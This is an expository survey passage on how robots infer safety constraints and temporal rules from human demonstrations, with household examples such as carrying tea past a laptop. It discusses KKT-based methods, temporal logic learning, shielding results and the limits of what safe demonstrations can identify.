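Boxes describe a laptop reasonably well, but a tree or a curved vase would need many. In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) identify where a path touches the unknown constraint before choosing any shape to represent it. For each moment, they set the unknown constraint's multiplier to zero and check whether the known limits alone can account for the path. If those limits cannot, the path must be touching the unknown constraint. In one test, the check correctly attributed a car's curved path to its limited turning ability rather than to an unknown constraint.

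At each touching point, the KKT conditions also determine which way the boundary faces, provided that only one direction satisfies them. They do not determine how steeply c rises beyond the boundary, because a larger multiplier and a gentler slope give the same product. The team fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, to the points and directions. It gives a best estimate everywhere and becomes less certain further from the data.

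With 25 demonstrations of a quadrotor avoiding a tree-like obstacle, the Gaussian process's best estimate wrongly marked 0.6 per cent of states as safe, compared with 14.9 per cent for a model made of six boxes. Adding a safety margin of 2.33 standard deviations reduced that error to zero, to three decimal places, but wrongly marked 38 per cent of states as unsafe. When the obstacle consisted of two boxes and the box method was given this information, it made no errors, while the Gaussian process wrongly marked 3.2 per cent of states as safe.

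Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, avoid the integer program. They assume that every limit is flat, like a wall, and that the motion is linear. If the learner knows how many limits there are and when the path touches each one, enough independent touching points fix them exactly, just as two points fix a line. Otherwise, their algorithm looks for the limit and multipliers that minimise

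‖stationarity error‖² + ‖complementary slackness error‖² + small penalties on large values

while keeping every demonstrated state allowed. These errors are the KKT residuals. The algorithm alternates between finding the best multipliers for the current limit and the best limit for those multipliers, both of which are easy least-squares problems. It adds limits one at a time until the residuals stop falling noticeably. It can settle on an answer that is not the best one, so the paper suggests running it several times.

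With ten demonstrations in a two-dimensional test, Papadimitriou and Li's algorithm recovered most of the safe region, while the box-based method of Chou and colleagues found only rectangles around the demonstrated paths. The true limits were straight lines, the shape the algorithm assumes. The algorithm also worked from a single demonstration on a simulated arm that did not follow its planned path exactly. But flat limits can only enclose a safe region without holes or dents, so they cannot represent a laptop in the middle of a table that the robot must avoid.

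### One expert run with learned dynamics

All these methods need the equations of motion. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn a model of the motion instead. For each of four simulated robots, they trained a neural network on one expert run, put the network into a mixed-integer program based on the KKT conditions, and solved for a single unknown number.

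| Robot | Unknown number | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Squared distance to keep from an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 |
| Quadcopter | Squared distance to keep from an obstacle | 64 | 64 |
| HalfCheetah | Lowest permitted horizontal position | −3.0 | −2.98 |
| BlockedAnt | Lowest permitted horizontal position | −3.0 | −2.05 |

The learned constraints were close to the true ones on three robots. The Swimmer error looks larger than it is because the distance is squared, and the recovered distance is 0.22 instead of 0.20. On BlockedAnt, a four-legged robot, the learned limit excluded almost a third of the permitted ground between 0 and −3. Zhang and colleagues note that this is consistent with the larger KKT residuals in that robot's demonstrations, which means they satisfied the optimality conditions less well.

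The conditions determine the direction of the error. The learned limit cannot forbid any state the expert visited (feasibility), and it must lie at a visited state whenever a multiplier is positive (complementary slackness). With one unknown number, the learned limit is therefore the expert's closest approach to the true one, so an expert who turns back early produces a limit that is too strict. All three errors in the table are of this kind. ICSDICE, the method that learns from recorded data, was given the same formula and additional, less careful runs. It put the limit at −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for BlockedAnt, and the second would let the robot run well past the true boundary.

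Knowing the formula made a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a neural network and trained on about 50 expert runs per robot, the KKT conditions alone were roughly no better than chance at distinguishing safe from unsafe states on four of five robots. Their full method therefore adds counterfactual trajectories, which are runs the expert could have chosen but did not.

### How much data the assumptions save

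Scobee and Sastry's likelihood search could infer constraints that did not exist when it had fewer than ten demonstrations. The benchmark data for ICSDICE contain 50,000 expert steps and another 200,000 from policies that may violate the constraint. By contrast, a KKT method that is given the shape of the constraint has worked with one to six demonstrations.

Much of the reduction in demonstrations comes from knowing the constraint's shape, because the demonstrations then have to determine only a few numbers. The Gaussian-process tests, which did not assume a shape, used between 4 and 50 demonstrations. Under the KKT conditions, a single detour also counts as proof of a constraint, whereas in the likelihood model it is only evidence, which further independent detours strengthen. An identical second demonstration adds no information under the KKT conditions, but it gives the solver more to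 compute.

### A person tidying a kitchen

Someone putting knives away while talking on the phone may walk a wide curve around the table. The KKT conditions do not distinguish this from a curve around something dangerous, so the robot may learn a constraint that does not exist. As with the likelihood search, one careless demonstration can also rule out a real constraint, because even the version of the program for imperfect demonstrations never forbids a state that a demonstrator visited.

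Measurement errors cause a similar problem. If a camera places the hand a centimetre from where it was, the path may seem to miss a limit that it touched. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) describes correct identification of the active limits as a restrictive assumption when demonstrations are noisy. Its method replaces strict limits with penalties and worked better than traditional approaches on three simulated systems, but it estimates what the demonstrator wanted rather than the constraint.

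The methods also need to know, at least roughly, what the person wanted. Chou and colleagues tested this by leaving the weights in the cost function unknown. With 20 unknown weights that all penalised longer paths, the program still recovered the whole constraint. With only two unknown weights, which could be positive or negative, it guaranteed nothing, because the demonstrator might have wanted the longest path. A person tidying up usually prefers short trips, but may also want to keep quiet or avoid a wet patch of floor. If the cost function leaves out the wet patch, the robot may learn it as a safety constraint.

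Learning the reward from data does not easily solve this, because the KKT conditions use the reward's gradient, and a model can predict rewards well while getting the gradient wrong. When Zhang and colleagues used a learned reward in their full method, HalfCheetah broke the limit on about 134 of every 1,000 steps. Training the reward model to also match the true gradient cut this to 51, but that requires the true reward formula.

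Slopes are also a problem for the motion itself, because a plate moves smoothly through the air but changes its motion abruptly when a hand grips it or it hits a shelf. Zhang and colleagues prove that small errors in the learned motion model cause at most proportionately small errors in the recovered limit, but only for smooth models and under further technical conditions.

Finally, someone has to supply a suitable form for the constraint. A box around a child cannot express that a knife should point away from the child unless someone has chosen points on the knife to measure from, such as its tip and handle. The Gaussian-process method does not need a box, but someone still has to specify which measurements matter. It also covers only limits that a robot can check one moment at a time, which excludes rules about order, such as washing the chopping board after cutting raw chicken and before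 making a salad.

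## Learning rules about order and timing from demonstrations

A robot that cooks should turn off the hob before it leaves the kitchen. A forbidden region on a floor plan can't express this rule, because the doorway is safe to cross when the hob is off and unsafe when it is on. If the robot's state records whether the hob is on, the rule can be expressed as a forbidden region of states in which the robot is outside the kitchen and the hob is on. Rules about a chopping board are harder to express because the robot can't tell from the present scene whether the board has held raw chicken since it was last washed, so it needs a memory. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, point out that adding such memories to the state quickly becomes intractable when the learner doesn't know which past events matter. For example, ten yes-or-no memories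 multiply the number of states by 1,024.

Deadlines cause the same difficulty. *SafeMind* (2025) is a safety benchmark for robots and other agents controlled by language models. It covers actions taken in a dangerous order, such as opening a pressure cooker before releasing the pressure, and missed deadlines, such as failing to turn off a stove within two steps.

### Four operators and two household rules

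Temporal logic describes whole traces, which are records of the facts that hold at each step. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain its main operators:

- G p ("always"): p holds at every step from now on.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.
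- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.

With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the two kitchen rules are:

G( hob on → (in kitchen U hob off) )

G( chicken on board → (¬salad on board U board washed) )

The first rule requires the robot to stay in the kitchen whenever the hob is on, until the hob is off. Since "until" requires the second fact to come true, the rule also forbids leaving the hob on for ever. Small changes in wording can change what a rule allows. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for checking the safety of household agents, includes the rule G(oven on → F oven off), which a robot could satisfy by leaving the oven unattended all afternoon and turning it off in the evening. A timed version prevents this by requiring the oven to be off within ten minutes.

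The "next" operator, X, suits immediate reactions, such as G(smoke alarm → X robot stopped). How soon the robot must stop depends on the length of a time step, which engineers may set to a tenth of a second or let run until some fact changes.

### Robustness as a margin

Signal temporal logic replaces true-or-false facts with measurements and adds time windows to the operators. It gives each trace a number, its robustness, which is positive when the trace satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it. For a simple requirement such as "distance minus 0.5 metres is at least 0", the robustness is the distance minus 0.5 metres. When two requirements are joined by "and", the result is the smaller of their robustness values, and with "or" it is the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

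Suppose a cautious household wants the robot to stay in the kitchen until the hotplate has cooled to 60 °C:

(metres inside the doorway ≥ 0) U (60 − plate temperature ≥ 0)

For "until", the calculation takes the smaller of two values at each moment the wait could end: the temperature margin at that moment and the worst distance margin up to then. The result is the largest of these smaller values.

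| Minute | Metres inside the doorway | Plate temperature (°C) | Margin if the wait ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 180 | min(−120, 2.0) = −120 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 120 | min(−60, 1.5) = −60 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 50 | min(10, 0.4) = 0.4 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 40 | min(20, −1.0) = −1.0 |

The best result is 0.4, so the robot obeyed the rule with 40 centimetres to spare. If it had already been half a metre outside at minute 2, the robustness would have been −0.5. The calculation compares degrees with metres as if they were the same unit, so the margin doesn't mean much until someone chooses sensible scales.

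### What good traces alone leave open

Language models can write such rules after a robot has failed, but a robot can also infer them from recordings. If every recording shows acceptable behaviour, two useless rules will fit the recordings perfectly. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) describes both. One is the formula "true", which permits everything, including leaving with the hob on. The other permits only the recorded traces, so a robot with recordings of a family cooking dinner on five evenings could cook only by repeating one of them exactly. A 1967 result by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold implies that examples of acceptable behaviour alone, however many there are, cannot in general identify the exact formula.

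Roy and colleagues limit the formula's size and look for a formula that fits the demonstrations and has no stricter alternative within the limit. The size limit excludes a formula that just lists the five evenings, and the strictness requirement excludes "true", which permits everything, whenever a stricter short formula fits. Several formulas can still qualify, and the algorithm returns only one. The size limit also has to be chosen, and setting it too high brings back the overly narrow rules.

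*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extends a 2018 method that uses templates to narrow the choice of formulas. A rule can require that some fact always holds, that a subtask eventually gets done, or that one subtask comes before another (¬b U a, meaning that b must wait for a). A formula joins any number of these rules with "and". The learner starts with a probability for each formula, called the prior, and updates these probabilities with each demonstration.

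The update favours strict formulas. A demonstration that satisfies a formula with n clauses has a likelihood proportional to 2ⁿ, so ten demonstrations that satisfy two formulas favour the one with an extra clause by a factor of 1,024. The formula "true" has no clauses, so it soon becomes less probable than stricter formulas that the demonstrations also satisfy. When the researchers gave all satisfied formulas the same likelihood, the update favoured simple, uninformative ones. A demonstration that violates a formula makes it much less probable but doesn't rule it out, as it would in Scobee and Sastry's search.

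Shah and colleagues tested the method on 71 recordings of six people setting a dinner table. The true rules were to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, to place every piece the meal required, and to put down the large plate before the small one and the small one before the bowl. With a prior that allowed several separate sequences, the true formula was always among the five most probable. A prior that favoured longer sequences added a rule that the fork must go down before the spoon, which 67 of the 71 recordings happened to satisfy. Shah and colleagues consider such extra orderings restrictive but not incorrect. A robot that treated this one as a safety constraint would be unable to place the spoon if the fork was unavailable.

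### Comparison with random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ask how much more often people satisfy a rule than a robot acting at random would. Let p be the share of N demonstrations that satisfy the rule and q the probability that random actions satisfy it. If p is at least q, the rule's probability is roughly proportional to

exp( N [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] )

and otherwise it is 0. When all the demonstrations obey the rule, this simplifies to (1/q)ᴺ. Five demonstrations give a score of 100,000 to a rule that random actions satisfy 10 per cent of the time, and 1.7 to one they satisfy 90 per cent of the time. "True" scores 1.

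One test used a simulated robot on a grid, with the rules to reach a charger and avoid lava known in advance. Five demonstrations showed that after stepping in water the robot should also visit a drying tile before charging. The program picked exactly this rule from 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. But among rules that the same demonstrations satisfy, its score always ranks the narrowest first, so it would choose "repeat these five runs" if that rule were on the list of candidates.

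The list of candidate rules therefore matters as much as the score used to choose among them. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) made a related calculation practical for longer runs. The program in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searched far larger collections of rules, but people still supplied the small set of facts from which it built them.

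Random behaviour is also a poor comparison for many household limits. A robot moving at random would hardly ever turn on the hob, so it would nearly always satisfy the hob rule, and seeing the family follow the rule would add almost no evidence for it. A robot hurrying to finish dinner would be a more informative comparison because it would have a reason to leave early.

### Contrast between good and bad traces

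Bad traces rule out the formula "true", which accepts every trace. The learner looks for a short formula that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) did this without templates by translating the search into a logic problem for a general-purpose solver. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) notes that one earlier tool could not reliably learn formulas larger than size 15. If each operator and each fact counts as one, the hob rule has size 6, but three such rules joined by "and" have size 20.

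Sensor errors are especially harmful to learning rules about order, because one missed event can change whether a whole demonstration appears to follow the rule. If a sensor misses the hob being turned off, a careful demonstration looks like a violation. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) let the learner replace each trace with one that differs in at most k facts and misclassify a chosen share of traces. In their tests, this recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did. However, this tolerance could also make the learner treat a real violation, such as leaving the hob on, as a sensor error.

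Families rarely record bad traces, so *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) generates them with a policy trained to maximize reward. It alternates between learning the policy and learning the constraint, as Malik and colleagues did, but represents the constraint as a formula instead of a neural network. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates formulas to find one that is violated by as many of the policy's runs as possible but by none of the demonstrations.

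In one task, a simulated robot had to stay away from red regions throughout and from blue ones until it reached green. From 20 demonstrations, the method learned a formula with nearly the right structure and distances, such as 0.205 instead of 0.2 for red. Of the runs that obeyed the learned formula, 1.3 per cent broke the true one. The figure was 18.5 per cent when the task was to visit red, green and blue in that order. Enforcing the learned formula added further errors. When the robot had to insert a peg into holes at new angles, 63.3 per cent of its runs broke the true rule. Most of these violations were small, and Cho and colleagues partly blame the training method, which lets reward outweigh the constraint.

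A person can also label imagined traces. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, keep every formula that fits the answers so far and ask about a trace that one formula accepts and another rejects. For a robot that delivers objects, the question might be whether it may pick up a second object before delivering the first. When their program compared every remaining candidate, it identified all 36 target rules, using fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial labels. The answers came from a simulated teacher that never made mistakes.

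### EvoPlan

Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, make bad traces by altering good ones. They started with two sets of recordings, one of cars in traffic (nuPlan) and one of people steering robots by remote control along pavements (SCAND). Ten procedures and a language model then made each recording worse, for example by speeding it up or bringing the robot closer to a pedestrian. Each alteration specifies only which direction is worse, not where the limit lies. A search guided by a language model then proposed formulas and scored them by

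average ρ on the recordings − λ₁ × average of max(0, ρ) on the altered traces − λ₂ × complexity

where ρ is the robustness and the two weights λ set the strength of the penalties. The second term penalises rules that are trivially true, and the third discourages rules that memorise a route.

The driving data yielded rules to stop at red lights, keep a minimum distance and time to collision, and obey speed limits that depend on the lane. The pavement data yielded 17 clauses. One requires at least 0.48 metres of clearance at all times, and another raises this to 0.6 metres unless at least three people are nearby.

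The recordings largely determined the thresholds, since varying the size of the alterations 16-fold moved them by a median of 0.6 per cent. The altered traces had more effect on which clauses the search kept. Without them, its detection rate for the hardest type of alteration fell from 46 per cent to zero. The altered traces helped much less with collisions that nobody had designed. In a separate simulator, the pavement rules flagged 52 per cent of contacts with people, compared with 48 per cent for rules fitted without altered traces. The pavement rules also rejected 22 per cent of the recordings they were learned from, all of which showed acceptable behaviour.

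Nukapotula and colleagues then used the rules as a shield, a safety filter for policies that were not used to mine the rules. The shield predicts five steps ahead for each available action. If the policy's choice would break a rule and a person or object is close, the shield substitutes another action, chosen mainly by robustness. They tested the driving rules on a vision-language model that drove a simulated car, and the pavement rules on two navigation policies, each in 1,839 simulated runs among moving people.

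| Policy | Measure | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Driving model | Red lights run | 13 | 3 |
| Driving model | Routes completed | 32 | 30 |
| PointNav, which has a memory | Runs ending in a collision | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| PointNav, which has a memory | Successful runs | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Simple network without memory | Runs ending in a collision | 30.1% | 5.2% |
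| Simple network without memory | Successful runs | 32.1% | 32.7% |

The shield prevented many collisions, but the robot often failed to reach its goal instead. The share of runs in which it neither collided nor reached its goal rose from about 3 to 24 per cent for PointNav, and from 38 to 62 per cent for the simple network. This is the right trade-off for a hard limit, though a household would notice how often the robot failed to arrive.

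The simulator also gave the navigation shield people's exact positions, which a home robot would have to estimate. In the tests on a physical robot, a fixed one-metre clearance monitor, rather than the mined rules, triggered the replanning.

EvoPlan's grammar could express deadlines, but the search rarely chose them, and all 17 pavement clauses are "always" limits that a robot can check at a single moment. Its shielding results are therefore evidence for learned thresholds, but give little evidence about whether a robot could learn the hob rule from a family's cooking. *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, uses such rules, but its researchers wrote them by hand: the pan must never burn, and the stove must be off at the end.

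## What safe demonstrations cannot tell the robot

Several constraints may explain a robot's safe demonstrations equally well, however many it records. A constraint is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind could single it out. The limit on carrying tea over a laptop is often not identifiable from safe demonstrations, for several reasons.

### Places nobody visits

Suppose a family carries tea around the house for a month, and nobody takes a full cup over the laptop, behind the sofa or into the bathroom. They avoid the laptop because a spill would ruin it. They don't go behind the sofa because that way is longer, and they don't take tea into the bathroom because nobody drinks it there. The recordings show no visits to any of the three places.

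A robot that knows the reward can infer that the laptop is off limits, because only the route over it would have saved time. It can't tell whether the other two places are safe. A power strip on the floor behind the sofa would give the family a good reason to keep tea away, but the recordings would look the same with or without it.

Safe demonstrations don't show whether the places they never visit are forbidden, so most learning methods rely on an assumption. Liu and colleagues explain in their benchmark paper that these methods take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. Such a method would leave the robot free to go behind the sofa, where no demonstration went, even if there is a power strip there. A method that forbids every unvisited place would instead stop the robot from bringing tea to someone in the bath if no demonstration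 had entered the bathroom.

### Preferences that look like constraints

In the earlier example, the route over the laptop took 4 steps and the route round the table took 6. Five trips round the table favoured a constraint by a factor of about 42,000, but the only alternative was that people didn't mind crossing the laptop at all. Suppose instead that they dislike it as much as six extra steps. The short route then costs 4 + 6 = 10, and the long route has probability

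e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.982

Five long trips have probability 0.91 under a dislike of crossing and 1 under a constraint, so they favour the constraint by a factor of only 1.1. Reaching a factor of 10 would take 127 trips without a crossing. If the dislike is worth 20 steps, reaching that factor would take about 150 million trips. No number of trips can rule out every penalty, because a large enough penalty always fits almost as well as a constraint.

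If chairs block the usual route and the detour grows to 12 steps, a robot that has learned the six-step penalty will usually carry the tea over the laptop, while one that has learned a constraint will not.

### Unknown rewards

Both calculations assume that the robot knows what people want. Suppose it doesn't, and the long route passes a window with a pleasant view. If the view is worth six steps, the long route counts as 6 − 6 = 0 steps and the short one as 4, so the long route again has probability 0.982. A six-step penalty at the laptop and a six-step bonus at the window predict the same trips, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two routes' step totals.

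The same exchange is possible in general. A person who maximises r under a constraint on approaching the laptop behaves like a person with no constraint and the reward r − λc, where λc is the penalty for approaching it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this makes it tempting to ignore constraints and learn the modified reward, but the match is exact only under a technical condition (strict convexity), which a bonus for varied behaviour can supply. Without it, every policy that solves the constrained problem is also optimal for the modified reward, but policies that break the constraint may be optimal for it too.

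Counterfactual trajectories don't help here, because Zhang and colleagues use the assumed reward to generate them. If that reward leaves out the view, it gives every shortcut that misses the window a higher score than the demonstrator would, and the learner may mark all of those shortcuts as unsafe.

### When constraint inference is reward inference

Hugessen and colleagues prove when the two problems become the same. The learned cost in Kim and colleagues' game can absorb the weight λ whenever every non-negative multiple of a candidate cost is also a candidate. A network whose output must lie between 0 and 1 does not meet this condition, because tripling a cost of 0.5 gives 1.5.

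The second part of the theorem shows that an ordinary reward-learning method also solves the constraint problem by searching only for a correction to the known reward. This holds if rewards and costs are both weighted sums of the same features, with any weights allowed, and the set of policies is compact, a technical condition. On the five simulated robots in the standard benchmark, the team's full version of this approach collected significantly more reward before the first violation than an established constraint-learning method. It also had a lower violation rate on three of four summary statistics, though results varied a lot between runs on individual robots.

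Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that a penalty and a ban stop being equivalent when the environment changes. In a version of their example, an expert prefers a safe route that earns 1 to an unsafe one that earns 2, which a penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe route explains. If the routes earn 0.5 and 2.5 in a new environment, the unsafe route still earns 1 after the penalty, more than the safe one, and only a learned ban would exclude it.

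They found the same thing in four small grid worlds after raising the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubling the share of random moves from 5 to 10 per cent. Robots that carried over the penalties entered forbidden cells, while robots that carried over the learned constraints ended up avoiding them. For hard limits, they prove that a learned constraint keeps the robot out of every state-action pair forbidden in both environments. However, their bound on the data needed is larger for constraints than for penalties by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when the discount γ is 0.9.

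Hugessen and colleagues argued that a robot loses nothing by learning a penalty, because the learned function differs from the constraint only in scale. In the next task, the robot can enforce that function as a constraint and tune a new weight. In their survey, Liu and colleagues doubt that converting a learned reward into a constraint is simpler than learning the constraint directly.

Much of this disagreement depends on how the robot uses the learned penalty. If it subtracts the penalty from a new reward, Yue and colleagues are right that a larger gain can outweigh it. If it avoids every state with a positive penalty, no gain can outweigh the penalty, but the robot also treats every mild dislike as a ban. It may then refuse to walk past a neighbour's window because the family finds that slightly awkward.

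### The unsafe set in place of the failure set

Even when the robot correctly infers that a shortcut is unsafe, the demonstrations don't show where along it the harm occurs. The robot could rule out the shortcut by banning the first step towards the laptop, the step above the keyboard or the step after it. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning forbids every state from which the demonstrator could no longer be sure of avoiding harm.

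Their proof begins with a lemma about two demonstrators who have the same reward and the same robot. One avoids only the failure set, F, and the other avoids the whole unsafe set, B. No policy can guarantee staying out of F from a state in B, so a policy that is sure to avoid F never enters B. Since B contains F, a policy that avoids B also avoids F. Both demonstrators therefore choose from the same policies and pick the same best ones. It follows that avoiding any set that contains F and lies inside B would produce the same demonstrations.

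The lemma requires demonstrators to guard against the worst possible disturbance, so it doesn't cover someone who swings a full cup over the keyboard and happens not to be jostled.

The theorem then shows which of the possible sets a learner returns. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy that earns reward but also gets a bonus for varied behaviour. Because of the bonus, this policy visits every state at least occasionally. A classifier then compares its visits with the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

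c(s) = ln( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ is the share of time that each of them spends in s. If the learner spends 2 per cent of its time in a state and the expert 1 per cent, the score is ln 2, or about 0.7. If the expert spends only 0.01 per cent there, it is 5.3. If the expert never goes there, it is infinite. The expert never enters B, so every state in B gets an infinite score. Qadri and colleagues also assume that the expert visits every state outside B, so all other scores are finite, and the states with infinite scores are exactly the unsafe set. A single round of learning is enough.

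This last assumption, called full support, would require the family to carry tea through every safe position in the house from time to time. Any safe place they never visit also gets an infinite score, so the bathroom becomes forbidden again. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full support is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest combining many tasks, which together cover more of the space. But a spot that people pass through on one trip in 1,000 still has an 82 per cent chance of being missed in 200 recorded trips.

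### The experiment with two cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. The state was the car's position and heading. The agile car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the sluggish one, and a disturbance pushed both cars. For each car, the team trained programs that were given the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then applied the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues, which received only the demonstrations and the rewards.

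The team checked the learned constraints against each car's true unsafe set, which they computed from the equations of motion on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. The learned constraints resembled these sets. The agile car's forbidden region was close to the obstacle itself, while the sluggish car's was larger because that car had to start turning earlier. The team attributes the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations rarely covered.

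The agile car may also explain why earlier work missed the difference between the unsafe set and the failure set. The two sets are nearly identical for a robot that can stop or turn almost instantly, and much of the literature used such robots.

Learning the unsafe set is an advantage for a safety filter on the same robot, because the filter uses that set to determine when to intervene. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses learned constraints to train a neural network for such a filter.

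### Moving a constraint to another robot

A margin learned on one robot may be wrong for another. A robot that moves at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 0.6 metres per second, a heavy robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 0.36 metres, and a light one that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.09 metres. The two robots would learn different margins around the same cabinet from their demonstrations.

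Using the heavy robot's margin on the light robot only makes the light robot over-cautious, keeping it 36 centimetres away when 9 would do, but this can still prevent it from working. If the learner has stored the margin as a fixed distance, the margins around a table and a shelf 60 centimetres apart overlap, and the robot cannot pass between them to do a task on the other side.

Transferring a constraint from the light robot to the heavy one can cause a crash. If the heavy robot starts braking 9 centimetres from the cabinet, it is still moving at 0.52 metres per second when it hits. Qadri and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the new robot plans with its own dynamics. The heavy robot then treats the light robot's forbidden region as something it must never enter and calculates how early to brake. It behaves correctly if the light robot is agile enough that its unsafe set equals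 the failure set.

If the constraint covers speed as well as position, transferring it from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one doesn't make the sluggish robot over-cautious, although they describe it that way. Their own ordering puts the moderately agile robot's unsafe set inside the sluggish robot's, which the sluggish robot has to avoid anyway. The transfer adds unnecessary caution when the learner has stored only a distance. The sluggish robot then treats the 9-centimetre band as solid, adds its own 36 centimetres and begins to brake 45 centimetres from the cabinet.

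The same problem arises when a person demonstrates with their own hands, because the robot learns a margin suited to a human arm. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations on several systems and forbidding only what all the learned constraints forbid. For the two robots above, this gives the 9-centimetre margin, which is closer to the cabinet. But if one of the learned constraints wrongly leaves out a corner of the cabinet, the combined constraint leaves it out too. Qadri and colleagues also propose learning constraints from features that don't depend on how a robot moves.

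### Describing every constraint that fits

Some researchers respond to these ambiguities by describing all the constraints that fit the demonstrations. In their work on efficient exploration, Yue and colleagues call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is the best one available once the cost applies. For a hard limit, this is equivalent to their rule described earlier in the states the expert's policy covers. Only actions that would have earned more reward but that the expert did not take get a positive cost, and all other actions get zero cost.

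In the tea example, turning towards the laptop would save two steps, so any positive cost on that turn explains the demonstrations. The other actions that the expert never takes are given zero cost to keep the constraint minimal, but the demonstrations don't require this. If the constraint didn't have to be minimal, the learner could forbid or allow each of those actions, and 20 of them would give about a million constraints that all explain the same behaviour.

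Yue and colleagues show that the error in an estimated cost depends on the errors in the robot's models of the motion and of the expert's policy. As more data reduces these errors, the estimated set of feasible constraints approaches the true set, but more data does not make the true set smaller.

*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) proves a similar result for the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the objective is not. Suppose a person always parks a trolley in the corner of a room, where x = 0 and y = 0. Any objective that penalises both x and y explains this choice, whatever the two weights are. Watching the person park there 10,000 times gives a precise estimate of where the corner is but rules out none of these objectives.

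### Searching for many candidates

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, object to choosing the smallest constraint. They argue that it is intractable to find in continuous spaces, that the result depends heavily on how strongly the learner favours small constraints, and that people may not obey the smallest one. Their algorithm, ExICL, therefore searches for a varied set of feasible constraints, from which someone who knows the setting can choose.

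Earlier methods had to train a new policy to test each candidate, which makes a large collection too expensive. ExICL uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic trajectories through many small corrections. It trains this model once on recorded runs, both expert and non-expert. To test a candidate cost c, it steers the corrections towards trajectories with high reward and low cost, so that the probability of a trajectory τ becomes proportional to

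p(τ) × exp( Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] )

where p(τ) is the probability of τ under the unsteered model. If the generated trajectories match the expert's, the candidate is feasible. If they don't, the algorithm adjusts the cost much as Malik and colleagues do and tries again. The cost network also trains on noisy trajectories, because it has to judge them before the generator has finished removing the noise.

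After finding a feasible constraint, ExICL searches for another, using an extra term that favours costs unlike those it has already found. A second part of this term encourages the learner to forbid little, and varying the strength of that part produces stricter and looser candidates.

With ExICL, the robot reached the goal in three simulated mazes with an average cost of 0.01 or less, compared with 0.02, 1.20 and 0.14 with ICSDICE. A running robot collected a reward of about 5,300 before any violation with ExICL and about 2,300 with ICSDICE, while a four-legged robot collected about the same with either method. For the mazes, Zhao and colleagues used the candidate constraint that forbade the least, so those scores show that ExICL can find one good constraint, but not that a collection of constraints is more useful. In a separate test, the costs assigned to unsafe runs varied more among ExICL's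 candidates than among candidates produced by random restarts or added noise.

A varied collection of candidate constraints may still not include the true one, and somebody still has to choose among them. ExICL also needs recordings of non-expert runs, which a careful family may not have. But the collection can show a householder what is undecided. If one candidate forbids tea on the rug and another allows it, the householder can rule one out by answering a single question about the rug.

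### Data that would break the ties

To learn about places nobody has needed to visit, the robot needs tasks that give people a reason to go there. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. At home, the robot could ask someone to take tea to a guest on the far side of the rug. If crossing the rug would save six steps, a detour is about 400 times as likely under a constraint as under indifference. If the person walks across, the rug is allowed. The robot would also need trips with different stakes to distinguish a constraint from a strong preference.

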